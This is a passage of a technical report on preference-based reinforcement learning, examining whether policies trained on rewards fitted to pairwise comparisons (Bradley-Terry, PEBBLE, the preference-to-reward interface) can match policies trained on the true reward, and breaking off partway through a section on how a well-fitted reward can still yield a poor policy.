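# Can a policy trained on a reward learned from preferences match one trained on the true reward?

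## What is being compared, and what "asymptotic" means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, gets better at a task by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with later rewards discounted. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

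Suppose a robot arm must open a drawer and put a block inside. An engineer might write a reward function that gives a small reward at each step while the gripper is near the handle, more while the drawer is open, and the most once the block is inside. If an episode lasts 200 steps, its horizon is 200. Even this simple function is expensive to compute on a real robot, because it requires equipment to measure the drawer and track the block. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) lists equipment that earlier projects needed to compute a reward, including accelerometers on doors, thermal cameras for pouring and motion capture for moving objects. A person who could not write the function can often still watch two short clips of the arm and say which is better, and preference-based reinforcement learning starts from those answers.

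That gives two routes to a policy:

| | Training on the true reward | Training on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at each step | The true reward function | A learned reward, fitted to comparisons |
| Teacher's part | None | Says which of two clips is better |
| Policy training | A standard algorithm, for a set number of environment steps | The same algorithm, for the same number of steps |
| Cost | Environment steps | Environment steps plus comparisons (the label budget) |
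| Final judgement | True reward | True reward |

The left-hand column produces the oracle policy. The right-hand column involves two separate jobs, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes as learning what to achieve and learning how to achieve it. In practice the two run side by side. In the standard loop, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the policy acts in the environment and the teacher compares pairs of segments (clips of one or two seconds) cut from its behaviour. A neural network fits a reward to all the teacher's answers so far, and the policy trains on that network's output. The stated aim was to do nearly as well as reinforcement learning on the true reward, without access to it.

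This test is only possible where a true reward exists and the experimenter hides it from the learner. Both policies must also be trained with the same algorithm. *PEBBLE* builds on the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm, so it should be compared with SAC trained on the true reward. Compared with a weaker algorithm, it could look good for reasons unrelated to preferences.

### From comparisons to a reward

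The link between clips and rewards is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $\hat r$ for the learned reward and $\hat R(\sigma)$ for its sum over the steps of a segment $\sigma$. The model sets the probability that the teacher prefers segment 1 to segment 2 at

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2))}}.$$

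The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two sums. Suppose the learned reward adds up to 3.0 for a clip in which the arm pulls the drawer halfway open, and to 1.8 for a clip in which the gripper hovers at the handle. The difference is 1.2, so the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first clip is $1/(1+e^{-1.2})$, or about 0.77.

Fitting means choosing $\hat r$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the set $D$ of labelled pairs:

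$$L(\hat r)=-\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)\in D}\Big[\mu_1\log \hat P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)+\mu_2\log \hat P(\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1)\Big].$$

Here $\mu$ is (1, 0) if the teacher chose segment 1, (0, 1) if segment 2, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. This is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences. If the teacher prefers the half-open drawer, the pair adds 0.26 to the loss. If the teacher prefers the hovering gripper, it adds 1.46, and training pushes the two sums towards each other and eventually reverses their order.

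People also make mistakes, even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which changes the 0.77 to 0.74 and keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for these methods, simulates teachers by multiplying the sums by a rationality constant $\beta$. At $\beta=0$ the teacher chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit it always picks the segment with the higher true sum.

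### The constant that comparisons leave open

Adding 10 to the learned reward at every step raises the sum for each 25-step clip by 250, so the difference between the two sums stays at 1.2 and the prediction stays at 0.77. Comparisons between segments of equal length therefore cannot distinguish the two reward functions, however many are collected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy whose raw score has no absolute meaning. Christiano and colleagues handled this by rescaling the learned reward to a mean of zero.

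If every episode lasts 200 steps, the constant raises every policy's return by the same 2,000, so their ranking does not change. The constant also leaves the ranking unchanged in tasks that never end.

When episodes vary in length, adding a constant to the reward at each step can change which policy is best. Suppose the true reward is −1 per step, and the episode ends when the block is in the drawer or after 200 steps. A policy that finishes in 60 steps earns −60, and one that never finishes earns −200. If we add 2 per step, the first earns +60 and the second earns +200, so training on the shifted reward teaches the arm to keep the block out of the drawer, even though both rewards fit the comparisons equally well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make this argument in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), using a grid world in which the agent should reach a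 goal quickly. In their experiments on grid worlds where episodes end this way, the summed-reward model did very badly until they patched the problem.

The usual remedy is to make all episodes equally long. Christiano and colleagues removed the rule that ends an episode when the simulated robot falls over and added a penalty instead, partly because an early ending itself reveals information about the task. *imitation* (2022), an open-source library of reward-learning algorithms, advises against variable-length environments because they have confounded earlier evaluations.

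In principle, comparisons between clips of unequal length would determine the constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) allows a single step to be compared with an empty clip. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the step is preferred then depends only on that step's reward. It is hard to imagine asking a human rater to make this comparison, and *B-Pref* compares only segments of the same length.

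### Measuring the gap

$J(\pi)$ is the expected true return of a policy $\pi$. Theoretical work usually measures regret against the best possible policy $\pi^*$, which is $J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{pref}})$ and is never negative. Experimenters rarely know the best policy, so they report the gap to the oracle policy, $J(\pi_{\text{oracle}})-J(\pi_{\text{pref}})$. The two measures differ by $J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{oracle}})$, the amount by which the policy trained on the true reward falls short of the best possible one.

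The gap to the oracle policy can therefore be negative. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) reports such a case in Franka Kitchen, a simulated domain in which a robot handles a kettle, a microwave and cabinets. Policies trained on the learned reward did better than those trained on the true one, probably because of shaping. A learned reward may give credit for steps that usually lead to success, such as reaching for a drawer handle, while the true reward gives credit only at the end. This can make the learned reward easier to optimize when training time is limited.

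Returns on different tasks come in different units, and the normalised score removes them:

$$\text{score}=\frac{J(\pi_{\text{pref}})-J(\pi_{\text{random}})}{J(\pi_{\text{oracle}})-J(\pi_{\text{random}})}.$$

A normalised score of 0 means no better than random actions, 1 means level with the oracle policy, and values above 1 are possible. *B-Pref* uses a simpler ratio, the preference-trained return divided by the oracle return, with no random policy subtracted. This ratio changes when a constant is added to the reward. Suppose the drawer task gives a reward of −1 for every step the block is outside and 0 for every step it is inside, in episodes of exactly 200 steps, and the random, oracle and preference-trained policies earn −200, −50 and −80. The normalised score is 120/150, or 0.8, but the plain ratio is 1.6, which wrongly ranks the preference-trained policy above the oracle. Adding 1 to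 the reward at every step gives the same task with a reward of 1 for each step inside and 0 for each step outside. The ratio then becomes 0.8, and the normalised score stays at 0.8. For manipulation tasks, *B-Pref* uses success rates, and there the two measures agree wherever a random policy almost never succeeds.

### Three limits behind one word

"Asymptotic" performance is performance in the limit as the number of environment steps, the number of labels, or both grow. Papers differ in which of these they mean.

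**"Asymptotic" can mean that training steps grow while the number of labels stays fixed.** After the last comparison and the last refit, the learned reward function stops changing, so more steps bring no new information about what the teacher wants. True return climbs with steps and then flattens, though it can also peak and then fall while return under the learned reward keeps rising. The plateau is the true return of the policy the algorithm settles on under the learned reward, and it may be at the oracle policy's level or well below. For example, if no comparison ever distinguished a block in the drawer from a block held just above it, the arm may stop improving with the drawer open and the block still in its gripper, however long it trains. *PEBBLE* uses "asymptotic" in this sense, and its plots mark the final level of some methods with dotted lines. It reports runs with 400, 700 and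 1,400 labels, and each budget has its own plateau.

**The number of labels grows while the number of steps stays fixed.** The horizontal axis is now the label budget, and each point on the curve is a complete training run. One would expect the curve to rise steeply, then level off. The level it reaches depends on what unlimited comparisons could reveal, which Skalse and colleagues work out when they discuss asymptotic behaviour. If the teacher's errors follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, unlimited comparisons of segments of every length determine the reward of every transition that can occur. Comparisons of whole episodes determine less, but all the reward functions consistent with them have the same best policies on states the agent can reach.

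An error-free teacher's answers show only which of two segments is better, whereas a teacher whose error rate depends on how far apart the segments are also reveals the size of that gap. Suppose the arm can throw the block at the drawer, with an even chance of gaining 11 or losing 10, or leave it where it is for a reward of 0. Throwing is worth 0.5 on average, but if the gain were 9 instead of 11, it would be worth −0.5 and leaving the block would be better. An error-free teacher gives the same answers in both cases, ranking a hit above leaving the block and leaving the block above a miss. The numbers come from a proof by Knox and colleagues, who also construct counterexamples that involve no chance, for any fixed segment length. Most benchmark teachers are error-free, so a guarantee that relies on informative errors does not apply to them. Such a guarantee also assumes that every possible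 pair is compared repeatedly, whereas real comparisons cover only behaviour that some policy has produced.

Even with a perfect learned reward, a policy is limited by how long it trains. The fair comparison is then with the oracle policy, which is trained on the true reward, after the same number of steps. A policy trained on a shaped reward may outperform that oracle.

**Both labels and steps grow.** The plateau keeps rising because the teacher keeps comparing clips of the current policy, including its mistakes. Plotted against steps, performance rises in ever smaller jumps, and it reaches the oracle's level only if the new labels correct the errors that still matter. The result also depends on how fast labels are added. Christiano and colleagues reduced the labelling rate in inverse proportion to the steps already taken. The total therefore grows logarithmically, so going from one million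 steps to two million adds about as many labels as going from two million to four. They also found that asking every question at the start of training worked poorly. Of the three limits, closing the gap is most plausible in this one, though a finite experiment can provide only suggestive evidence about it.

### Two meanings of "oracle"

The word "oracle" has two meanings in this literature. Often it means the teacher. Christiano and colleagues call the program that answers their comparisons from the true reward a "synthetic oracle", and in *B-Pref* "Oracle" means the error-free simulated teacher. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) use the word for the costly source of labels that they want to consult less often. Elsewhere it means the baseline. When Lee and colleagues write in *PEBBLE* that a method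 matches its "oracle performance", they mean that it performs as well as the same algorithm trained on the true reward.

The baseline can also differ between papers. *PEARL* (2023) reports a method that reaches 93.2% of "oracle performance" on robotic manipulation, but its oracle is another preference-based method, trained on scripted labels. The figure therefore doesn't compare the method with training on the true reward. In this report, a *scripted teacher* is a program that answers comparisons using the true reward, and an *oracle policy* is a policy trained on the true reward itself.

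### Three positions

There are three main positions on whether the gap closes. The first is that a moderate number of comparisons, gathered while the policy trains, is enough for it to match the oracle policy. The second is that a learned reward can fit its comparisons well and still produce a poor policy, because training takes the policy into situations the comparisons did not cover. The third is that people do not judge clips by summed reward, so fitting a Bradley-Terry model to even unlimited comparisons can yield a reward whose best policy differs from the true reward's.

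## The case that comparisons are enough to match the true reward

The case that comparisons are enough rests on experiments and a proof. In simulation, policies trained on several hundred to several tens of thousands of comparisons have often performed about as well as policies trained on the true reward. The proof shows that, under certain assumptions, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm needs no extra environment steps when comparisons replace the reward. The algorithms that work in practice, however, do not satisfy the proof's assumptions.

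### Robots and Atari games in 2017

Christiano and colleagues trained the policy, questioned the teacher and refitted the reward all at the same time, so the reward kept changing while the policy was learning from it. For this reason they chose on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's behaviour and then discard it. These algorithms don't train on old experience scored with an outdated reward, but they need a great deal of new experience.

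The learned reward is the average of an ensemble of three neural networks, each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. Averaging reduces the effect of any one network's errors. Disagreement between the networks suggests where another answer would be useful, so the program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and sends the teacher those on which the three predictions differ most.

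Assuming that 10% of answers are random also protects the fit from mistaken clicks. A single mistake can add at most about 3.0 to the loss, however confident the network is. Without the assumption, one wrong answer on an obvious pair could add far more and distort the learned reward.

The first tests used eight simulated robotics tasks. Five involve moving a simulated body (a hopper, a walker, a swimmer, a cheetah and an ant), one involves reaching for a target with an arm, and two involve balancing pendulums. For each task, Christiano and colleagues compared four kinds of training:

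- 700 comparisons answered by a person, in a single run;
- 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons answered by a scripted teacher, averaged over five runs;
- the true reward, also averaged over five runs;
- for the ablations described below, 700 scripted comparisons with one component of the method removed.

With 700 labels, the policies trained on preferences nearly matched, on average, those trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, though their training was less stable and varied more between runs. With 1,400 scripted labels, average performance was slightly higher than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was better shaped. Human labels ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful, depending on the task, except on the ant task, where they were more useful.

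Raters took 3 to 5 seconds per answer, so 700 answers take about an hour at most. This result was so influential mainly because so little human time could replace a reward function. In the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Reducing the number of labels much further would therefore have saved little money.

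However, the robotics tasks favoured the method in two ways. Their true rewards are simple, each a polynomial of at most second degree in quantities such as position and velocity. Christiano and colleagues also removed the penalty for large torques from these rewards, because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. This makes sense for testing whether people can teach visible goals, but the match does not extend to parts of a reward that raters cannot see.

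The seven Atari games were harder. The reward network received only images of the screen, and the experimenters blacked out the score so that the network could not simply read it. The results with scripted labels varied by game:

| Games | Scripted labels compared with the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Close in the end, but slower to learn |
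| Space Invaders, Breakout | Never equal, though play improves substantially |
| Enduro | Difficult to learn, as it also is from the true reward |

Human raters answered 5,500 comparisons per game, with one run per game. On most games, the agent trained on their labels did about as well as one trained on the same number of scripted labels, or slightly worse. It often did about as well as one trained on 40% fewer scripted labels. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a driving game, human raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car, and the resulting agent outperformed the one trained on the true reward.

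Even the original experiment does not support the claim that comparisons always suffice. On Space Invaders and Breakout, the gap between policies trained on the learned reward and those trained on the true reward remained at every label budget tried. More labels did help on Breakout, where the typical score rose from 20 to 50. Still more labels, or training beyond 50 million steps, might close the gap, but these experiments cannot confirm that.

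### Why the questions must continue during training

The ablations help explain why collecting all the comparisons at the start worked poorly. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that did not occur in the early clips, and the reward network has to extrapolate. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The early comparisons had apparently trained the network to penalize losing points but not to reward scoring them.

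The strongest version of the claim that comparisons are enough to match the true reward applies only when the comparisons are gathered while the policy trains, because the teacher can then still see clips of behaviour that the learned reward overrates.

In another ablation, the scripted teacher gave the exact total reward of each segment instead of saying which segment was better, and the network learned to predict that number. Exact totals contain more information than comparisons, but comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the scale of the rewards varies so much that predicting exact totals becomes a difficult regression problem, while predicting which of two totals is larger is easier. On Atari, neither kind of label was consistently better. These results suggest that the information missing from comparisons was not the main obstacle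 on these tasks.

The robotics tasks needed many more comparisons to reach the same level of performance when the teacher compared single frames instead of clips. Longer clips were more helpful per comparison but less helpful per frame, and people needed some time to understand even a short clip. The experimenters therefore chose the shortest clips for which viewing time grew roughly in proportion to length.

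### PEBBLE: getting more from each answer

On-policy algorithms discard experience after using it, so training takes many environment steps. The policy keeps changing during those steps, and the teacher may have to answer more questions to keep the reward accurate. Lee and colleagues designed PEBBLE to reduce the number of both steps and questions. It adds a period of exploration before the first question and replaces the on-policy algorithm with SAC, which reuses old experience.

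**Exploration without a reward.** An untrained robot mostly twitches. Two clips of twitching tell a teacher little, and the answer tells the network little about walking or opening drawers. PEBBLE therefore spends its first 10,000 steps on exploration, with no task reward. For each state $s$ that the agent visits, the program finds the $k$-th nearest state among those already in memory, $s^{k}$, and pays an exploration reward of

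$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{k}\rVert .$$

The robot receives more reward for reaching states unlike those it has visited before. By the time the teacher sees the first clips, the robot has therefore tried a wider range of movements, which gives the teacher more varied behavior to compare.

PEBBLE fits an ensemble of three reward networks to the comparisons, using the same loss as before. By default, it selects pairs for comparison whose predicted outcome is closest to 50–50, a method Lee and colleagues call entropy-based sampling.

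**Relabelling.** SAC stores past transitions and their rewards in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly. This is efficient when the reward is fixed, but PEBBLE's reward changes after every batch of answers. Suppose the first version gave 0.8 for a gripper hovering at the drawer handle, and later comparisons reduce this to 0.2. Without a correction, the arm would keep training on thousands of stored transitions that still reward hovering at 0.8. PEBBLE therefore recalculates the reward of every stored transition whenever it refits the networks. This requires no new environment steps or answers, and it lets each answer improve what the arm learns from all its stored experience.

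The program then repeats a cycle of collecting comparisons, refitting, relabelling and training. On Walker and Cheetah, with the largest budget of 1,400 comparisons, it collected 140 every 20,000 steps, over ten sessions.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with a scripted teacher on three simulated locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: Cheetah-run, Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk. Their baseline, Preference PPO, was the method of Christiano and colleagues rebuilt with PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm. They compared each method with the same underlying algorithm trained on the true reward, and reported the mean and standard deviation over ten runs of each.

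With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward, but Preference PPO fell short of PPO trained on the true reward even with up to 2,100 comparisons. Whether a policy matches one trained on the true reward therefore depends partly on the algorithm, even when the teacher answers the same kind of question. Adding the exploration phase to Preference PPO improved its performance on Quadruped and Walker.

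Lee and colleagues describe the exploration phase only for the preference-trained agents, so the SAC baseline presumably did without it, which slightly complicates the comparison. The phase is short, at 10,000 steps, and the learning curves include those steps, but the test would be stricter if the baseline also began with this phase.

The ablations on Quadruped-walk, all with 1,400 comparisons, show what each part contributes. Relabelling improved performance significantly, and adding exploration then made learning faster and raised final performance. Comparing longer segments worked better than comparing single steps, as it had in 2017. Asking about uncertain pairs also worked better than asking about random ones on this task, but the choice of pairs made little difference on Walker and Cheetah.

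### Six manipulation tasks

The manipulation results are closer to the example of the arm and the drawer. Lee and colleagues used six tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles everyday objects. They randomised the start and goal positions, which is harder than the benchmark's usual single-task setting, where both are fixed. On all six tasks, PEBBLE matched the success rate of SAC trained on the true reward. It also outperformed Preference PPO on every task, with a similar number of labels or fewer.

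These matches took many more comparisons than the locomotion tasks did. The last column below gives the estimated time a person would need to answer the largest number of questions, at the 3 to 5 seconds per answer that raters took in 2017.

| Tasks | Label budgets | Answering time at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-run, Walker-walk, Quadruped-walk | 400 to 1,400 | 1 to 2 hours |
| Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open, Button Press | 2,500 to 10,000 | 8 to 14 hours |
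| Sweep Into, Drawer Open | 25,000 to 50,000 | 42 to 69 hours |

The estimate is rough, because the manipulation segments were only ten steps long and no person answered these questions. Still, it is hard to call the number of comparisons "moderate" if a person would need a working week or more to answer them for one simulated drawer. On Drawer Open and Sweep Into, the experiment shows that a policy can match the true reward with a scripted teacher, but it does not show that this is practical with a human one.

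Questions about uncertain pairs generally worked better than random questions on four of these tasks, and about as well on the other two, Drawer Close and Window Open. A likely explanation is that almost any set of comparisons on an easy task contains enough examples of success and failure, whereas random pairs on a harder task often show two clips in which nothing useful happens.

PEBBLE is still a common starting point. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) builds its main method on PEBBLE with SAC, and its plots on Meta-World and locomotion tasks include an oracle line. *PRIMT* (2025), which uses large pretrained models to give feedback, builds every method it compares on PEBBLE, with up to 20,000 labels.

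The standard objection to all these results is that the teacher is unrealistic. *SPEAR* (2026) criticises the field's reliance on scripted teachers that read the true reward, since the point of learning from preferences is to do without that reward. This is a fair criticism if the experiments are meant to show practical use, but it is less effective against the narrower claim that comparisons contain enough information, because a scripted teacher is the cleanest way to test that claim. The 2017 runs with human teachers also offer some reassurance, though there was only one run per task, and a member of the research team gave the answers for two of the eight robotics tasks.

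### A proof that comparisons can replace rewards

Anyone who knows the rewards of two trajectories can work out which is better, but knowing which is better does not reveal the rewards. Comparisons therefore seem to be a weaker signal, and one might expect learning from them to require more experience. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that for a large class of problems it does not. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

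Their idea is to leave the reinforcement learning algorithm alone and put a translator between it and the teacher. The algorithm requests a reward for a trajectory, and the translator supplies a number. Wang and colleagues call this the preference-to-reward interface. It relies on a link function $\sigma$, which turns a difference in reward into the probability that the teacher prefers one trajectory. In the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The interface works as follows:

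1. It starts with a set of candidate reward functions and runs a random policy once. The resulting trajectory, $\tau_0$, serves as a fixed reference.
2. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory $\tau$, the interface first checks whether it has already labelled $\tau$. If so, it returns the same number.
3. Otherwise, it calculates how much better $\tau$ is than $\tau_0$ according to each remaining candidate. If all the candidates agree to within a tolerance $2\varepsilon_0$, it returns the value from any one of them, and the teacher has nothing to do.
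4. If the candidates disagree, the teacher compares $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ a total of $m$ times. The interface takes the share of answers that favour $\tau$ and runs the link function backwards to obtain a reward difference.
5. It adds this label to its data and discards every candidate whose total squared error on the labels is too large.

Suppose $\tau$ shows the arm opening the drawer, $\tau_0$ shows the arm waving about, and the teacher prefers $\tau$ in 77 out of 100 comparisons. The logistic function gives a probability of 0.77 for a reward difference of 1.2, so the interface returns 1.2. The algorithm will soon discard any candidate that gives a very different value. When it later produces a similar trajectory, the remaining candidates may already give that trajectory similar values.

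All labels are relative to $\tau_0$, so they differ from the true rewards by a constant. This doesn't change which policy is best, because every episode here has the same length. The procedure also works when $\tau$ is a single state and action, so it can be used with standard algorithms that need a reward at every step.

Their main result, Theorem 4, concerns the cost of finding an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy, meaning one whose expected true return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If the underlying algorithm can find such a policy from true rewards with $C$ samples, then the algorithm with the interface also needs $C$ samples. The number of comparisons is at most of the order

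$$\frac{d^{2}}{\alpha^{2}\,g(\varepsilon)^{2}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The symbols have these meanings:

- $d$ is the eluder dimension of the candidate rewards, a measure of how many times the interface can meet a trajectory on which its earlier labels do not settle the answer. If the reward is a weighted sum of $n$ known features, $d$ is roughly $n$.
- $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible reward differences. If the slope is small, a large change in reward barely changes the teacher's answers.
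- $g(\varepsilon)$ is the largest error in the reward labels that the underlying algorithm can tolerate while still finding an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy.

The formula follows from two counts, the number of trajectories on which the interface consults the teacher and the number of repeated comparisons needed on each. The interface consults the teacher only when candidates that fit all earlier labels still disagree on a trajectory, which by the definition of $d$ can happen at most about $d$ times. An average of $m$ yes-or-no answers is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, and converting it into a reward difference can multiply the error by $1/\alpha$. To keep the total error over up to $d$ trajectories small enough, the error on each must stay below roughly $g(\varepsilon)/\sqrt{d}$, so $m$ must be about $d/(\alpha^2 g(\varepsilon)^2)$. Multiplying this by $d$ gives the formula.

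Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of 10 features, so that $d$ is about 10, and the algorithm tolerates errors of 0.1. With a logistic link, $\alpha$ is 0.1 if two trajectories never differ by more than about 2 units of reward. The formula then gives $100/(0.01\times0.01)$, or one million comparisons, which is several hundred times what PEBBLE used on its locomotion tasks. The theorem covers the worst case, so a typical task may need far fewer, but it doesn't explain why 1,400 were enough.

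Most importantly, the interface does not add to the number of samples needed, because the underlying algorithm does all the exploring and the interface only labels what it finds. Wang and colleagues compare this with two simpler approaches. In the first, a teacher answers a question about every sample, so the teacher's workload grows with the length of training, and training has to pause for each answer. In the second, the whole reward function is learned before training starts. Without a good existing dataset, this requires exploring the environment well enough to judge every possible policy, which is at least as hard as the original learning problem. The poor results in 2017 when questions were asked only early in training are consistent with this argument.

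The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The true reward is one of the candidates.
- The link function is known, and its slope never falls below some $\alpha$ greater than zero.
- The underlying algorithm tolerates small errors in its rewards.

For problems with a limited number of states and actions, these requirements are mild. If an episode has $H$ steps and each reward is wrong by at most $\varepsilon/4H$, the total error over an episode is at most $\varepsilon/4$. An algorithm that finds an $\varepsilon/2$-optimal policy for the slightly wrong rewards therefore finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy for the true ones. Wang and colleagues combine the interface with a known algorithm and obtain bounds of about $H^3|S||A|/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and $H^2|S|^2|A|^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Doubling the number of states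 doubles the first bound and quadruples the second. The only extra work caused by not seeing the reward is the teacher's comparisons, and there can be many of them.

If the theorem's assumptions hold, then however small we choose $\varepsilon$, enough steps and enough comparisons will bring the policy's true return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. A finite experiment could not establish this for every $\varepsilon$. Because the guarantee concerns the true return, it also rules out a learned reward that fits its comparisons well but leads to a bad policy.

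### What the proof does not cover

None of this carries over directly to neural networks. Most obviously, PEBBLE cannot keep track of every reward function that fits the answers so far. It keeps three networks and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. This resembles step 3 of the interface, but all three networks can agree on a trajectory and be wrong, in which case PEBBLE does not query the teacher. The theorem rules this out because, with high probability, the true reward is always among the candidates, so if all the candidates agree, they are correct.

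The number $d$ can also be enormous. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) proves that even for single ReLU units with $n$ inputs, the eluder dimension is at least $(R/4\varepsilon)^{n/2}$, where $R$ limits the scale of the functions and $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy required. With 20 inputs and $R/4\varepsilon=10$, this is at least ten billion, which the theorem's bound would then square. The upper limit is therefore too high to be useful, although this doesn't prove that a network needs that many comparisons.

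Wang and colleagues show how to convert any algorithm with a known sample requirement $C$ into one that tolerates errors of $1/C$. This makes the theorem very general, but the tolerated error shrinks as $C$ grows. If the algorithm needs 10,000 episodes, the labels must be accurate to 0.0001, and the factor $1/g(\varepsilon)^2$ alone is 100 million. The number of comparisons would then grow with the square of the number of samples, which loses the main advantage over asking about every sample. SAC with neural networks has no known $C$ for tasks like opening a drawer, so the theorem gives no guarantee there, because it only shows that preferences add no samples to an algorithm's existing guarantee.

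The bound also gives no guarantee for error-free teachers, which both the 2017 robotics tests and PEBBLE used. Such a teacher's probability of preferring a segment jumps from 0% to 100% where the difference in reward is zero. The slope is zero everywhere else, which makes the bound infinite. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify in this case. PEBBLE nevertheless matched SAC with an error-free teacher. Perhaps the benchmark tasks contain few risky choices in which the exact size of a reward matters, so getting the order of the segments right is usually enough.

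Even when the teacher's errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, $\alpha$ can shrink exponentially as episodes get longer. However, *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has since presented an algorithm, designed for language models, that needs a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the scale of the reward.

More recent theory comes a little closer to practice. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also use an existing reinforcement learning algorithm as a component, but they do not require it to tolerate errors in its rewards. It only has to return a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, for any reward that it receives. In each round, their method does the following:

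1. It fits a reward to all comparisons so far.
2. It adds random noise to the fitted reward, with more noise where the comparisons leave more uncertainty.
3. It trains a policy on this noisy reward.
4. The teacher compares one trajectory from the new policy with one from the previous policy.

The noise replaces the interface's check on every remaining candidate. If the reward is too high in an unexplored region, the policy will go there, and the teacher's next answer will help correct the reward. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from the best possible policy over $T$ rounds is at most of the order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3/T}$, again omitting logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of features in the reward, and $\kappa$ is one divided by the smallest slope of the link function. Halving this limit takes about four times as many rounds.

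In practice, the existing algorithm can be PPO or SAC, though neither has been proven to find a nearly optimal policy with neural networks. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues report that their method was competitive with training on the true reward while using few comparisons. Their proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features known in advance. For the arm and the drawer, someone would already have to supply measurements such as the distance from the gripper to the handle and the position of the block, and the comparisons would only need to determine how much weight each one gets. PEBBLE's networks have to find a suitable combination of measurements themselves, and there is still no proof that a practical number of comparisons is enough for that.

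## The case that a well-fitted reward can still train a poor policy

Training moves a policy towards behaviour that scores highly under the learned reward, including behaviour that does so only because the reward is wrong. A reward that is accurate on nearly all its training data can therefore produce a bad policy if its few errors affect the behaviour the policy learns. Wang and colleagues' proof rules this out, but not for a neural network fitted to a limited set of comparisons.

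### Where the gap comes from

As before, $J$ is the true return and $\pi^*$ the best policy. Write $\hat J$ for the return under the learned reward and $\hat\pi$ for the policy trained on it. Adding and subtracting the learned returns of the two policies splits the gap into three parts:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)}_{\text{reward error on the best policy}}+\underbrace{\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{optimisation error}}+\underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{reward error on the trained policy}}$$

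The reward error on the best policy, $\pi^*$, is how much the learned reward underrates it, and the reward error on the trained policy is how much the learned reward overrates it. The optimisation error is zero or negative if training finds the policy with the highest learned return, and positive if the trained policy has a lower learned return than $\pi^*$. The same split works with the oracle policy in place of $\pi^*$.

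Suppose the drawer task lasts 50 steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The best policy has a true return of 40 and a learned return of 38. The trained policy has a true return of 20 and a learned return of 45. The gap of 20 between their true returns is the sum of 2 for underrating the best policy (40 − 38), −7 for optimisation (38 − 45) and 25 for overrating the trained policy (45 − 20).

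Overrating tends to be the larger problem because training chooses $\hat\pi$ for its high learned return, which favours policies that the learned reward overrates. The best policy does not depend on the learned reward, so errors in it along that policy's path can be positive or negative.

If the learned reward is never wrong by more than $e$ at any step, neither reward error can exceed $He$ over an episode of $H$ steps, so with exact optimisation the gap is at most $2He$. For $H=50$ and $e=0.01$, that is 1 out of a possible 50. Adding a constant to the learned reward at every step changes the two reward errors by equal and opposite amounts, which cancel, so $e$ only has to limit the error that remains after subtracting the best-fitting constant.

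### From error everywhere to error on the data

Nobody can check a reward network on every state and action. An experimenter can estimate its average error on data like the training data, but to bound the performance gap between the two policies, they would also need to measure how well those data cover what a policy does.

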